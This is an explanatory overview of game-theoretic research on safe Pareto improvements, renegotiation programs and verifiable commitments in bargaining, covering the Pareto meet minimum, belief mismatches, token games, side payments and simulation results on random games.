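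The second reply relies on the tie-breaking assumption, but many players won't need it. Any player 1 who thinks they might face an opponent who accepts slot 3 but not slot 1 strictly gains by adding the projection, provided nobody punishes it. Only a player certain never to meet such an opponent is indifferent. The more serious question is whether anyone would punish it.

### How much the minimum is worth

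The guarantee is most useful where conflict is far worse than giving in. In the version of Chicken described earlier, a driver who swerves alone gets 1, and each driver gets −9 if they crash. The PMM is (1, 1), so each driver would be 10 better off than in a crash. In the Costly War game, each nation gains 50 compared with a war.

The minimum looks much worse when compared with a fair deal. In any pure division where one side can take everything, a player's worst efficient outcome is to get nothing. The guarantee in the Costly War game is therefore worth the same as surrendering the whole territory, while an even split would give each nation 50. Both nations can end up with this minimum payoff even though neither has surrendered.

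The minimum also doesn't have to be peaceful, because only the payoffs count. The nations could each get 0 on average by tossing a coin to choose between a war and an even split. Likewise, if both drivers swerve with probability five sixths and crash with probability one sixth, each gets 1 on average. A definition based on expected payoffs treats this lottery as no worse than each driver getting 1 for certain.

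In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the guarantee is worthless. The PMM is (0, 0), because each player gets 0 in the efficient outcome where they cooperate and the other defects. But mutual defection gives each player a payoff of 1, and either player can secure at least that much by defecting. The projections of mutual defection have only (1, 1) in common, so adding them doesn't help the players to cooperate.

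The minimum also depends on options that nobody may ever use. Suppose the Scheduling Game had a fourth slot worth 3.5 to player 1 and 0.2 to player 2. This outcome would be efficient because no other outcome gives player 1 as much. Player 2's guaranteed payoff would therefore drop from 1 to 0.2, even though the original three slots would still be available.

Players may do better than the minimum, but DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that no higher payoff can be guaranteed under their assumptions.

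### Finnveden's objection

In the defence of Assumption 8, player 2's set is held fixed, and the question is whether the extension adds anything to it that would hurt player 1. But player 2 chooses that set, so Finnveden's objection to unconditional fallbacks applies. If player 1's program adds the projection whatever player 2 does, player 2 loses less from a failed demand.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. The players' defaults clash, and player 2 is choosing between two fixed sets. The cautious set contains only the fair coin toss, which player 1 is sure to accept and which gives each player a payoff of 2. The bold set contains slots 2 and 3 but not the toss. If player 2 refuses the toss, player 1's program accepts slot 2, which is worth 3 to player 2, with probability $s$, and otherwise accepts only the toss.

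Without the extension, a failed demand leads to a clash, so the bold set earns player 2 an expected $3s$. This beats the sure 2 only if $s$ is above two thirds. With the extension, player 1's program responds to the failed demand by adding slot 3. Player 2 then gets 1 instead of 0, and the bold set earns

$$3s + (1-s) = 1 + 2s,$$

which beats 2 whenever $s$ is above one half.

For any $s$ between one half and two thirds, player 2 is cautious if player 1's program lacks the extension and bold if player 2 expects the program to have it. At $s = 0.6$, the bold set is worth 1.8 to player 2 without the extension and 2.2 with it. The change makes player 1 worse off, because player 1 would have averaged 2 from the toss but gets 1 against the bold set, whether the players meet in slot 2 or slot 3.

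Theorem 3 doesn't exclude such a case. The bold set is fixed, so player 2's program doesn't treat an extended program any differently, and Assumption 8 holds. Once player 2 has chosen the bold set, player 1 is also better off with the extension than without it. The loss exists only relative to what player 2 would have chosen without expecting the extension, much like the safety-net effect with single renegotiation functions.

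The assumption itself fails if player 2's program checks for the extension and is bold only when it finds one. Player 1 then does better by leaving the extension out. However, the definition already doesn't protect this kind of opponent. Player 1's original program would have agreed with this opponent on the toss, so the extended program adds the projection of the toss, which contains only outcomes worth 2 to each player. If player 1's program doesn't give way, the players clash and both get 0. Player 2 is better off writing the bold set into the program from the start, where player 1's program can't detect it as a reaction to the extension.

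### The proposed repair and what the authors now claim

In their notice to readers, the authors concede that, given how they defined the extension, it is questionable to argue that player 2 has no incentive to punish it. They propose a repair in which player 1 adds the projection only if player 2 doesn't punish the addition. In the example, the bold set would then lose its fallback and again be worth only $3s$, and player 2 would need $s$ to be above two thirds.

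The repair works in that example only if player 1's program can detect that player 2's set is narrower *because of* the extension. This is easy if player 2's program reacts openly, since player 1's program can work out how it would have responded to the original. A fixed set gives no such evidence, because the same text could come from a player who would have insisted on slot 2 anyway. Refusing slot 3 to that player would bring back the clash that the extension was meant to prevent. Participation independence has a similar problem, because it too depends on what a player would have done in other circumstances. DiGiovanni hopes to write a corrected version of the paper.

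The authors have since become more cautious about the result. Their summary originally listed "mild assumptions on players' beliefs" among the requirements, but since an edit on 4 July 2026 it has described these assumptions as arguably strong. The authors also used to call it mild to assume that nobody will bargain harder against a player who extends, because nobody would benefit from doing so. They now present that reasoning only as the intuition behind the assumption.

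The revised summary still contains a promise of a proof under weak assumptions, and the copy of *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* on the research group's website still has the old wording. The old wording also remains in the abstract of the conference version, where DiGiovanni and colleagues state that subjectively optimal play guarantees players at least these payoffs.

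The authors still claim that if players are certain the extension won't be punished, each has an incentive to add it, and together they secure the PMM. They no longer claim that this certainty is easy to achieve. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda also warns that players may not adopt SPIs at all, because AI systems or the people overseeing them might lock in commitments that are incompatible with an SPI or that weaken the other side's incentive to agree to one.

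## Why differing beliefs can leave players close to that minimum

Even if players are guaranteed the Pareto meet minimum, they may get little more. In the Scheduling Game with joint lotteries, the minimum is 1 each, and a fair coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each player 2. But two players who each submit the program that is best given their beliefs may get only about 1.1 each. Both know all the payoffs but are wrong about each other's programs.

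### Why a player might offer so little

Suppose the players' defaults clash. Each player accepts any outcome that gives both at least 1, but caps what the other can get. A cap of 1.1 leaves the other player almost nothing above the minimum, while a cap of 2 allows the coin toss. The table shows what the players get if the selection function picks an efficient outcome from the overlap of their sets.

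| | Player 2 caps player 1 at 1.1 | Player 2 caps player 1 at 2 | Player 2 caps player 1 at 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 caps player 2 at 1.1** | 1.1, 1.1 | 2, 1.1 | 2.9, 1.1 |
| **Player 1 caps player 2 at 2** | 1.1, 2 | 2, 2 | from (2.9, 1.1) to (2, 2) |

Player 1 never gains by raising the cap from 1.1 to 2. In the first two columns, player 1's payoff stays the same and only player 2 benefits. In the last column, player 1 may lose, because the overlap now contains the coin toss as well as (2.9, 1.1), and the selection function could pick either of them or something in between.

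Against these three opponents, the low cap is therefore at least as good as the high one. It is strictly better if player 1 sees any chance of facing the third opponent and the selection function wouldn't pick (2.9, 1.1). If player 2 reasons the same way, both set the low cap and get 1.1.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* uses the Costly War game to explain why a player might expect an opponent to concede as much as the third one does. Aliceland thinks Bobbesia will almost certainly name Aliceland's best outcome as the replacement for a war. Bobbesia might do this out of self-interest. It may expect its own aggressive demand to succeed most of the time, and expect that when the demand fails, Aliceland will have insisted on everything too. Naming the same replacement as Aliceland would then get Bobbesia 0 instead of −50.

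Given this belief, Aliceland does best by naming its own favourite outcome and rejecting all others. It only has to think that Bobbesia expects it to be stubborn, not that Bobbesia is foolish or generous. According to the summary, such extreme commitments may be unlikely, but Aliceland would at least not want to go along with every proposal, because Bobbesia could then demand any share it liked.

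### Renegotiating more than once

If one round of renegotiation leaves the players at (1.1, 1.1), they could try again from there. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this in an appendix, where they define iterated CSR programs. Such a program contains a default program and a separate set-valued renegotiation function for each of $K$ rounds. Their Algorithm 3 starts like Algorithm 2, but repeats the renegotiation step $K$ times, each time using both players' functions for that round. Each round starts from the outcome of the previous one, and leaves it unchanged if the players' sets don't overlap. The programs complete all the rounds before either acts.

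One might expect many rounds to take the players well above the minimum, especially if each round has to improve on the last. Proposition 5 shows that they need not. It applies to games that meet three conditions:

- The game isn't zero-sum.
- The feasible payoffs form a continuous set that contains the whole Pareto meet, which consists of the outcomes that give every player at least the PMM.
- Whenever one player gets their best feasible payoff, every other player gets less than their own best.

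The Scheduling Game with joint lotteries meets all three. For example, player 1 can get 3 only in slot 1, where player 2 gets 1.

For any such game, choose any number of rounds $K$ and any margin $\Delta_i > 0$ for each player, however small. According to the proposition, there is a subjective equilibrium $(\mathbf{p}^*, \boldsymbol{\beta})$ of iterated programs in which the players strictly improve on the current outcome round after round, and yet

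$$U_i(\mathbf{p}^*) \le u_i^{\mathrm{PMM}} + \Delta_i \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

The beliefs in this equilibrium also satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 3. Each player is certain that the other's sets don't depend on their own, so nobody fears punishment for being generous. Repairing Theorem 3 would therefore guarantee the minimum but wouldn't raise it.

### Two rounds, and a gain of 0.1

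For example, suppose $K = 2$ and the margin is 0.1. On the Pareto frontier of the Scheduling Game, the two payoffs add up to 4, so player 1 can get 2.9 if player 2 gets 1.1. Player 1 caps player 2's payoff at 1.05 in the first round and 1.1 in the second. Player 1 is sure that player 2 will set much higher caps on player 1's payoff, 1.95 and then 2.9. Player 2 sets the same low caps on player 1's payoff and is just as sure that player 1 will set the high ones.

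| Round | Player 1's cap on player 2 | Cap player 1 expects from player 2 | Result player 1 expects | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.95 | 1.95, 1.05 | 1.05, 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 2.9, 1.1 | 1.1, 1.1 |

Both rounds improve the outcome for both players, but the players finish at (1.1, 1.1), although each had expected 2.9. That final outcome is worth the same to them as meeting in slot 3 with 90% probability and tossing the coin with 10%.

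Player 1 has a good reason not to offer more. If player 2 won't let player 1 have more than 2.9, player 1 can let player 2 have up to 1.1 without losing anything, but anything beyond that could come out of player 1's own share. Offering more in an early round is no safer, because player 2 keeps any gain in later rounds. For example, if player 1 let player 2 have 1.5 in the first round, player 1 could end up with at most 2.5.

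Even with ten rounds of renegotiation, players starting at (1, 1) could raise their caps by only 0.01 each time and finish at (1.1, 1.1). A rule that each round must give both players at least another 0.1 would take them to at least (2, 2), but only if they agreed in every round, and either player could stop the process by returning an empty set.

### Holding out for the last tenth

Player 1 might also wonder whether player 2 would concede everything and allow player 1 the full 3. In their proof, DiGiovanni and colleagues allow for this with some probability $\beta$. Player 1 could then refuse 2.9 in the last round. If player 2 does concede everything, player 1 gets at most 3. If not, the last round fails and player 1 keeps the result of the round before, which is 1.95 with two rounds and 2.71 with ten. With $K$ rounds, accepting 2.9 is sure to be better than holding out if

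$$\beta < \frac{1.9}{1.9 + 0.1K}.$$

The threshold is about 0.90 for two rounds and 0.66 for ten. It falls with more rounds because less depends on the last round.

These figures only show when player 1 should settle for 2.9, not that player 1 should offer player 2 the extra 0.1. Player 1 could accept 2.9 and still cap player 2's payoff at 1. Player 1 loses nothing by doing this against an opponent who allows 2.9, and gets 3 against one who allows 3. The proof omits this option. If $\beta$ is above zero, player 1 may therefore strictly prefer to offer nothing beyond the minimum.

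The proposition still holds, because $\beta$ can be set to zero. Player 1 is then certain of getting no more than 2.9 and is indifferent between offering 0.1 and offering less, so the offer of 0.1 is still optimal. If both players offered nothing, they would end up at exactly (1, 1). The oversight therefore affects only the claim that the outcome keeps improving, and the players end up no further from the minimum.

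### What economists found about talking before play

The same minimum appears in older work on players who can talk but can't make binding commitments. In *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, Rabin (1994) studied two players who talk before they play a game whose payoffs both know. His main result is that if the players are in equilibrium and talk for long enough, each gets at least what they would get in their worst Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium. In the Scheduling Game, that minimum is 1. He rejected the stronger claim that talk always leads to an efficient equilibrium.

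The result depends on assuming equilibrium. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that it fails under Rabin's weaker concept of negotiated rationalizability, where players can be wrong about each other's strategies.

For players whose beliefs don't match, Rabin used negotiated rationalizability to derive bounds on the payoffs they expect when they can talk without limit, as Crawford (1998) reports in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*. But a player can expect a high payoff and get a very low one, as player 1 does in the two-round example.

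Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. *A suggested interpretation of some experimental results on preplay communication* (Costa-Gomes, 2002) adapted Rabin's non-equilibrium model to two sets of earlier experiments. In one set, people sent structured messages before playing Battle of the Sexes, a game much like the Scheduling Game without slot 3. In the other, they bargained freely. The data from both were generally consistent with the model, although the players were people exchanging messages rather than programs that could read each other.

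Players can stay near the minimum even when their beliefs about each other are correct. Crawford describes a model by Joseph Farrell in which two players simultaneously announce what they intend to do in Battle of the Sexes. If the announcements fit together, the players carry them out. Otherwise they announce again, and if the last round also fails, they choose without any agreement. Farrell assumed that both players use the same randomized strategy and that each knows the other's odds. He found that extra rounds help, but that even unlimited rounds don't make the result fully efficient.

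The model gives low payoffs in the Scheduling Game without slot 3. When the players can't talk, each picks their own favourite slot three times in four and expects 0.75. One round of announcements raises this to 0.975 and two rounds to about 0.9997. With more rounds, the expected payoff approaches but never exceeds the PMM of 1, which is half of what a coin toss would give them. A player who gives way gets 1, so as the expected payoff from another round approaches 1, players lose almost nothing by holding out and nearly always do.

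Taking turns doesn't seem to remove the problem. Santos (1991), in *Cheap-talk pregame communication*, extended Farrell's framework to symmetric games with any finite number of actions and studied announcements made one after another. DiGiovanni and colleagues cite Santos (2000) for results analogous to Rabin's when players alternate, where the players again secure the minimum in equilibrium.

Stronger assumptions give better results in *Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2020), which studies coordination games where players talk before playing and each has private preferences over the outcomes. The paper considers only renegotiation-proof equilibria, using "renegotiation" in the older economic sense. In these equilibria, players never miscoordinate, and they play the outcome they both prefer whenever there is one. But this approach, like Rabin's main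 result, assumes that players are in equilibrium, and the players in Proposition 5 aren't.

### Beliefs that would lead to more

Proposition 5 shows that *some* beliefs leave players near the minimum, but not how common such beliefs are. The proof uses rather special beliefs, in which player 1 is certain that player 2 will accept a small share if that is all player 1 offers. If player 1 expected player 2 to insist on a fair deal, offering a small share might no longer be player 1's best choice.

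Suppose there is one round, and player 1 thinks that with probability $t$, player 2 accepts only the coin toss and slot 3. Otherwise, player 2 caps player 1's payoff at 2.9, as before. If player 1 caps player 2's payoff at 1.1, player 1 gets 1 in the first case. Adding the coin toss to player 1's set raises this to 2, but may reduce player 1's payoff in the second case from 2.9 to 2. If it does, adding the toss to a fixed set is worthwhile only when $t$ is above about 47%.

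Player 1 can avoid this trade-off with a conditional set that accepts the coin toss only if the opponent's program refuses (2.9, 1.1). Player 1 then gets 2 from the insistent opponent and still gets 2.9 from the generous one, which is better than leaving out the toss for any $t$ above zero. If both players do this, each refuses the other's lopsided deal, so both accept the toss and get 2.

Like other fallbacks, though, the toss gives an opponent who would have settled for 1.1 a reason to refuse. If player 1 thinks player 2's program will check for a toss and refuse if it finds one, player 1 may prefer to leave it out. So players can do well if they expect others to be firm but fair, but are likely to stay near the minimum if they expect others to give way unless given a reason to refuse.

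Repeated rounds could also raise payoffs above the minimum, because each round's function can depend on the current outcome. In the two-round example, player 1 expects to have 1.95 after the first round. If it has only 1.05, player 2 is less generous than it expected, and its program could respond by accepting the coin toss. Player 1 has ruled out this possibility, so it expects neither to gain nor to lose by including that response. DiGiovanni and colleagues elsewhere assume that players accept more outcomes whenever this doesn't lower their expected payoff. Taken literally, that assumption would lead both players to the coin toss, but Proposition 5 doesn't use it. Player 1 might still refuse the coin toss if there were a small chance that player 2 starts with a low cap and concedes at the end.

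Players could also agree beforehand on which outcomes to discuss. *Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication* extends Rabin's model to players who negotiate over only a focal set of equilibria, and explores how this can make the result more efficient. If both players in the Scheduling Game considered only lotteries worth at least 1.5 to each, the worst efficient outcome under discussion would give a player 1.5 instead of 1.

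*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns against relying on an even split, though it is an obvious focal point in a symmetric game. Players' beliefs may lead them away from it even there, and most real bargaining problems aren't symmetric. The summary also mentions a 2022 proposal by a writer called Diffractor for a cooperative bargaining solution that uses the PMM as the disagreement point. In the Scheduling Game, any efficient rule that treated the players alike would then pick an outcome worth 2 to each. But the proposal doesn't address how players would come to adopt the same rule.

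### When a player's own choice is evidence

So far, player 1 has treated player 2's program as fixed. The results of DiGiovanni and colleagues require players to treat the others' programs as independent of their own. According to the summary, a player may do this because they believe their own commitment gives negligible evidence about what the others commit to, or because they ignore such evidence. A causal decision theorist ignores it because causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by its effects.

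Both can fail if two players reason in much the same way. Player 1, about to set a cap of 1.1, might think that player 2 is in the same position and is probably about to set the same cap. A player who takes this evidence into account may choose differently.

Return to the table of caps, and let $\rho$ be the probability that player 2 sets the same cap as player 1, whichever that is. Otherwise, player 2 caps player 1 at 2.9. A cap of 1.1 then gives player 1 an expected

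$$1.1\rho + 2.9(1-\rho) = 2.9 - 1.8\rho,$$

while a cap of 2 gives at least 2. The higher cap is therefore better whenever $\rho$ is above one half. A causal decision theorist with the same beliefs would still set the low cap, because raising it doesn't cause player 2 to raise theirs. The choice resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma between near-copies.

This example may overstate how much correlation helps. In an asymmetric game, it isn't clear what would count as both players making the same choice. Correlation could also weaken the case for the minimum itself. If player 1 takes its own decision to add the Pareto meet projection as evidence that player 2 has added it too and is bargaining harder as a result, player 1 might prefer to leave it out, even if adding it has no effect on player 2's program. The summary lists correlated commitments as an open question.

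### When one player commits first

Independence also fails if the players commit in sequence, because whoever commits second can read the other player's program first and so has no mistaken beliefs about it. Suppose player 2 commits first, to a program that accepts only slot 3 and (1.1, 2.9). Player 1 can then see that no better outcome is available, and gets slightly more by accepting (1.1, 2.9) than in slot 3.

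The result is efficient, but player 2 gets nearly all the gains. Each player would therefore like to commit first, and if both rush to do so without seeing the other's program, they are playing the simultaneous game again. Participation independence is meant to keep players in such settings from losing bargaining power by offering to renegotiate, but it doesn't determine who commits first.

Another complication, according to DiGiovanni and colleagues, is that the first player's decision whether to use a renegotiation program could reveal private information to the second. For example, a country that offers to replace a war with a lottery may reveal that it expects to do badly in the war.

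## When players disagree about what the default outcome is worth

The players in the previous section were wrong about each other's programs, but they agreed on what every outcome was worth to each of them. Renegotiation depends on that agreement because a renegotiation function can replace the default outcome only with one that is no worse for either player. If the players disagree about what the default is worth, there may be no such outcome.

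Suppose countries A and B are about to go to war over a territory worth 100 units. The winner will take all of it, and the war will cost each side $c$. A puts its chance of winning at 70%, and B puts its own at 60%. At least one of them is wrong, since the two chances add up to 130%. A expects $70-c$ from the war and B expects $60-c$. They could instead hold a lottery that gives A the territory with probability $p$ and B otherwise. A accepts if $100p \ge 70-c$, and B accepts if $100(1-p) \ge 60-c$. Adding the two conditions gives

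$$100 \ge 130 - 2c, \quad\text{so}\quad c \ge 15.$$

If the war would destroy 20 units for each side, both accept any lottery that gives A a chance between 50% and 60%. If it would destroy 10 units for each side, A insists on a chance of at least 60% and B on at least 50%, so no lottery works, even though the war would destroy 20 units in total. Splitting the territory doesn't help, because there are still only 100 units to share. If the countries agreed on the odds of winning the war, they could find an acceptable lottery whenever fighting would destroy something for each side.

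An improvement may still be possible if it doesn't change the disputed odds. Suppose the countries agree to fight without their most destructive weapons, which cuts each country's cost from 10 to 4. If neither thinks this changes its chances of winning, A expects 66 instead of 60, and B expects 56 instead of 50. Each gains 6 by its own estimate, whoever is right about the odds. The drawback is that they still fight. DiGiovanni's example of a takeover attempt without a doomsday device has the same form.

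### Disagreement about what will happen

Players who agree on the value of every outcome may still disagree about which one they would reach by default. In the version of Chicken described earlier, when one driver dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the one who swerves gets 1, so a fair coin toss to decide who dares is worth 3 to each. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out, neither driver will want the toss if each expects to be the one who dares. This holds even if the drivers can sign a binding agreement beforehand. A driver who privately expects to do worse also has a reason to hide it, since admitting it would invite the other to dare.

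Renegotiation programs avoid this problem because they compute the default outcome instead of forecasting it, so a driver who was right to expect 5 still gets 5. But this works only if each side has a default program that the other can read and run. Oesterheld, Conitzer and Sauerberg have developed several constructions that need neither a forecast nor a readable default.

### The same game with a harmless clash

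One of these constructions is behind Oesterheld and Conitzer's Demand Game, the earlier example of two countries that want the same desert. Each country's representative can demand the desert or refrain, with or without raising an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer give these payoffs:

| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
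| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country does better with an army whatever the other does, so representatives left to themselves will end up in the top left quarter of the table. The two countries restrict them to the bottom right quarter and tell them to treat a clash there as worth −3 instead of its true value of 1. The representatives now face the same four pairs of payoffs as in the top left quarter.

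The countries need the false payoff for the clash as well as the ban on armies. With only the ban, demanding would be better than refraining whatever the other side did, so both representatives would demand and each country would get 1. A country whose representative would otherwise have won the desert unopposed would lose a point. The false payoff gives the representatives as much reason to avoid a clash as before, even though a clash is now harmless.

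For example, in the game's symmetric equilibrium each representative demands with probability one quarter, so they clash one time in sixteen, and the change raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't have to expect this equilibrium to accept the change. Each could be sure that its own representative will win the desert and still have no objection.

To make the argument general, Oesterheld and Conitzer write $\Pi(\Gamma)$ for the outcome that the representatives would reach in a game $\Gamma$. Nobody needs to know what this outcome is, only how it relates to the outcome of another game. An outcome correspondence expresses such a relation. If $\Phi$ assigns to each outcome of $\Gamma$ a set of outcomes of $\Gamma'$, then

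$$\Gamma \sim_\Phi \Gamma' \quad\text{means that}\quad \Pi(\Gamma') \in \Phi(\Pi(\Gamma)) \text{ with certainty.}$$

In the Demand Game, $\Phi$ links a clash with armies to a clash without them, and so on for the other three outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a changed game is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on the original exactly when some correspondence between them links every outcome only to outcomes that are at least as good for every player. The proof is short, and the real difficulty is to justify the correspondence. They rely on two assumptions about the representatives:

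1. They never play a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some other action whatever the other side does. Removing such an action doesn't change how they play.
2. If two games have no strictly dominated actions and are isomorphic, the representatives play them in the same way. Games are isomorphic if their actions match one to one and each player's payoffs in one game are a rescaled version of those in the other, $u_i(a) = \lambda_i\, u_i'(\Phi(a)) + c_i$ with $\lambda_i > 0$.

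The first assumption reduces the Demand Game to its top left quarter, and the second links that quarter to the changed game. The first assumption is standard in game theory, but Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that it becomes implausible if the representatives can make further commitments or if they play repeatedly.

The second assumption is easier to doubt. People often coordinate on an option because of its name or setting, which the payoffs don't capture. A representative might be bolder when no soldiers are involved, even with instructions to treat the clash as a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters belongs in the description of the game, so the assumption either doesn't apply or requires the players to carry the context over too. This saves the assumption but means it covers fewer games. They also show that the two assumptions are consistent by imagining representatives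 who look up every game in a book with one page for each kind of reduced game. Such representatives are possible, but that isn't evidence that real ones behave like them.

Each country's instructions also have to depend on the other's, or one could profit by sending an army against an unarmed neighbour. Each can tell its representative to play the changed game if the other's instructions are identical, and otherwise to demand with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can reach any SPI in an equilibrium of this kind, provided that each player's default payoff is at least the lowest payoff the other could hold them to.

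### Finding such a game

The Demand Game contains a harmless copy of the part that the representatives would play. In other games, someone has to search for such a copy, first by removing dominated actions, which is quick, and then by looking for a way to match the remaining actions to actions in the full game so that every outcome corresponds to one that is at least as good for both players.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a suitable match exists is NP-complete, even with two players. So a proposed match is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every large game. The proof relates the problem to finding a copy of one network inside another. But the difficulty depends mostly on how many actions survive the first step. If the players have $m$ actions in total and $l$ survive, the search takes at most on the order of $m^l$ steps. For the Demand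 Game that is $8^4 = 4{,}096$, which a computer can handle easily.

The problem becomes easy if the representatives can play with meaningless tokens, and the players then translate each combination of tokens into a lottery over outcomes of the original game. The players can improve each inefficient outcome separately, so they only need to check whether the representatives might reach an inefficient outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that this may not work if coordination changes what the outcomes are worth. In Chicken, for example, a driver might win admiration only by taking a real risk.

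*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers a principal who chooses which game other agents play. The principal might want to favour one of the players, the group or itself. It faces the same difficulty as the two countries, because when games have several equilibria, it can be unclear which of two games is better. Outcome correspondences can help here too, because they limit which pairs of outcomes two games can have. The principal can safely switch games if, in every pair allowed by these limits, the new game's outcome is no worse than the original's by the principal's own standard.

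### Promises that anyone can check afterwards

In the Demand Game, each country has to trust that the other's representative really treats a harmless clash as a war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, argue that this requires a lot of insight into how the representative makes decisions, which seems unattainable if people with a stake in the decision make it in their heads. They study ex post verifiable commitments, which are promises that others can check afterwards from what the players did. A court could enforce such a promise, or a player could keep it to protect their reputation.

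The simplest approach is a promise not to use certain actions. In one example, Alice and Bob negotiate a contract, and each chooses how much to demand. Alice, a lawyer, can hide loopholes in the text, and Bob can insist on a simple contract to limit the damage. By default, Alice uses loopholes and Bob insists on a simple contract. If Alice credibly promises not to use loopholes, Bob no longer needs the contract to be simple. Each player's payoff then rises by exactly 1 for every combination of demands, so the promise gives neither player a reason to demand more or less. Bob can check that Alice kept her promise by having someone read the contract.

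A token game handles cases where giving up an action isn't enough. Suppose two countries dispute a sea route opened by melting ice, and each can assert its claim by sending its navy or by making an announcement. They first promise to respond to each combination of choices with a particular lottery over real actions. Then they write their choices on slips of paper and reveal them together.

| Country 1, country 2 | Original payoffs | Payoffs with tokens |
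|---|---|---|
| Announcement, announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Navy, announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Announcement, navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Navy, navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

If each country expects to get 5, they can't agree on a single outcome, since no outcome gives both more than 3.5. But they can agree on the token game, because it improves each of the four outcomes for at least one country and makes none of them worse for either.

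The improvement comes from actions that claim the whole route, including the part inside the other country's territory. Neither country would take such an action on its own, because it is dominated: a country that does so alone provokes international outrage. If both do it, one with its navy and the other by announcement, the payoffs are 8 and −1, a higher total than any outcome in the table. To produce (5, 2), the countries choose this outcome with probability two thirds and its mirror image with probability one third. To produce (−4, −4), they choose with equal probability between joint control and a real naval war over the disputed part.

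The countries keep this much war because every payoff $v$ has to become $0.6v + 2$, which preserves the incentives. In both games, country 1 prefers to send its navy if it thinks the probability that country 2 will make an announcement is above 10/13 (about 77%). The players can therefore keep their real goals and play the new game themselves, unlike the representatives in the Demand Game.

The third kind of promise resembles renegotiation. If all players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they can promise to respond to each default outcome with a better one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that an SPI of this kind exists whenever the game still has an inefficient outcome after the players remove dominated actions. If only one player adjusts their own action in this way, finding an SPI is NP-hard. In the workshop version, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) note that these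 joint promises achieve as much as the earlier token arrangement for representatives.

The other promises vary in how hard they are to find. Deciding whether any promise to give up actions would work is NP-complete, but a computer can quickly decide whether a token game with lotteries would work.

### Burning, paying and betting

Token games can't help in ordinary Chicken. To preserve the incentives, a token game has to transform each player's payoffs along a straight line, $v \mapsto m_i v + b_i$ with $m_i > 0$. It also has to leave every efficient outcome unchanged, because any gain for one player there would hurt the other. In Chicken, both (5, 1) and (1, 5) are efficient, so each driver's line has to map 5 to 5 and 1 to 1. The only line that does this is $v \mapsto v$, so the token game has the same payoffs as the original game.

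In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld add three abilities that loosen these limits. The first is burning utility, or destroying some of one's own payoff. This helps when one player's payoffs must stay fixed while the other's rise. In one of their games, an outcome worth (4, 0) has to become (5, 0), but the only suitable way to give player 1 more also gives player 2 more. The players can choose an outcome worth (5, 5) and have player 2 burn 5. In two-player games that have no SPI without burning, burning can help only one of the players.

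The second is to make side payments, so that an outcome has to stay fixed only if it has the highest total payoff in the game. In ordinary Chicken this still fixes both (5, 1) and (1, 5), which each total 6. But if driver 1 gets 6 for daring alone, that outcome has the highest total, and the drivers can improve all of driver 1's other payoffs. Driver 1 then loses only 6 in a crash instead of 9, while driver 2's payoffs don't change.

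The third is to involve an outsider, which works in ordinary Chicken. Each driver chooses a token, Dare or Swerve, but on the road both swerve regardless, which is worth 3 to each. They then make payments so that each ends up with the payoff their tokens would have produced in the original game. If one chose Dare and the other Swerve, the driver who chose Swerve pays the other 2, leaving the daring driver with 5 and the swerving driver with 1. If both chose Dare, each pays 12 and ends up at −9, as in a real crash. The total of 24 goes to an outsider who bought the right to it beforehand.

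That right is worth something to anyone who thinks a double Dare is possible. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver dares with probability one sixth, so the outsider can expect to collect 24 one time in 36. That makes the right worth two thirds on average, and the outsider might pay that much for it. The drivers share this sum and keep it whatever happens. Their total expected payoff rises from 5⅓ to 6, the most the game allows, and nobody crashes. The sale gives them no extra reason to dare, because a double Dare still hurts them as much as a crash would.

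The last claim holds only with some precautions. The drivers must not commit to a strategy before the sale, or they could raise the price by making a double Dare more likely. The buyer must have no influence on the drivers, and they must not learn the price until they have played, because the price could reveal the buyer's forecast. The scheme also assumes that the drivers can transfer any amount of utility without loss. This is reasonable for a trade dispute, but hardly for a fatal crash or a nuclear war, where no payment could hurt as much as the real outcome.

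### How often these methods work

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested changed goals and several kinds of token game on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with every payoff drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For each game and method, they removed strictly dominated actions and looked for the SPI with the largest gain in the players' total payoff, weighting all remaining outcomes equally. For comparison, they included simple agreements, in which the players commit to one outcome or lottery that is at least as good for both as anything they might otherwise reach.

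| Method | Games with an SPI | Games where each player gains from some SPI | Mean gain in total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Simple agreement with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Changed goals for representatives | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Changed goals with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 0.049 |
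| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 0.151 |

Token games with payments are far ahead in the first column, mainly because of games where only one player can gain, which make up 33% of all games. In the second column, they are barely ahead of changed goals with payments. A player who gains nothing from an SPI has no reason to refuse it, but also no reason to put effort into it.

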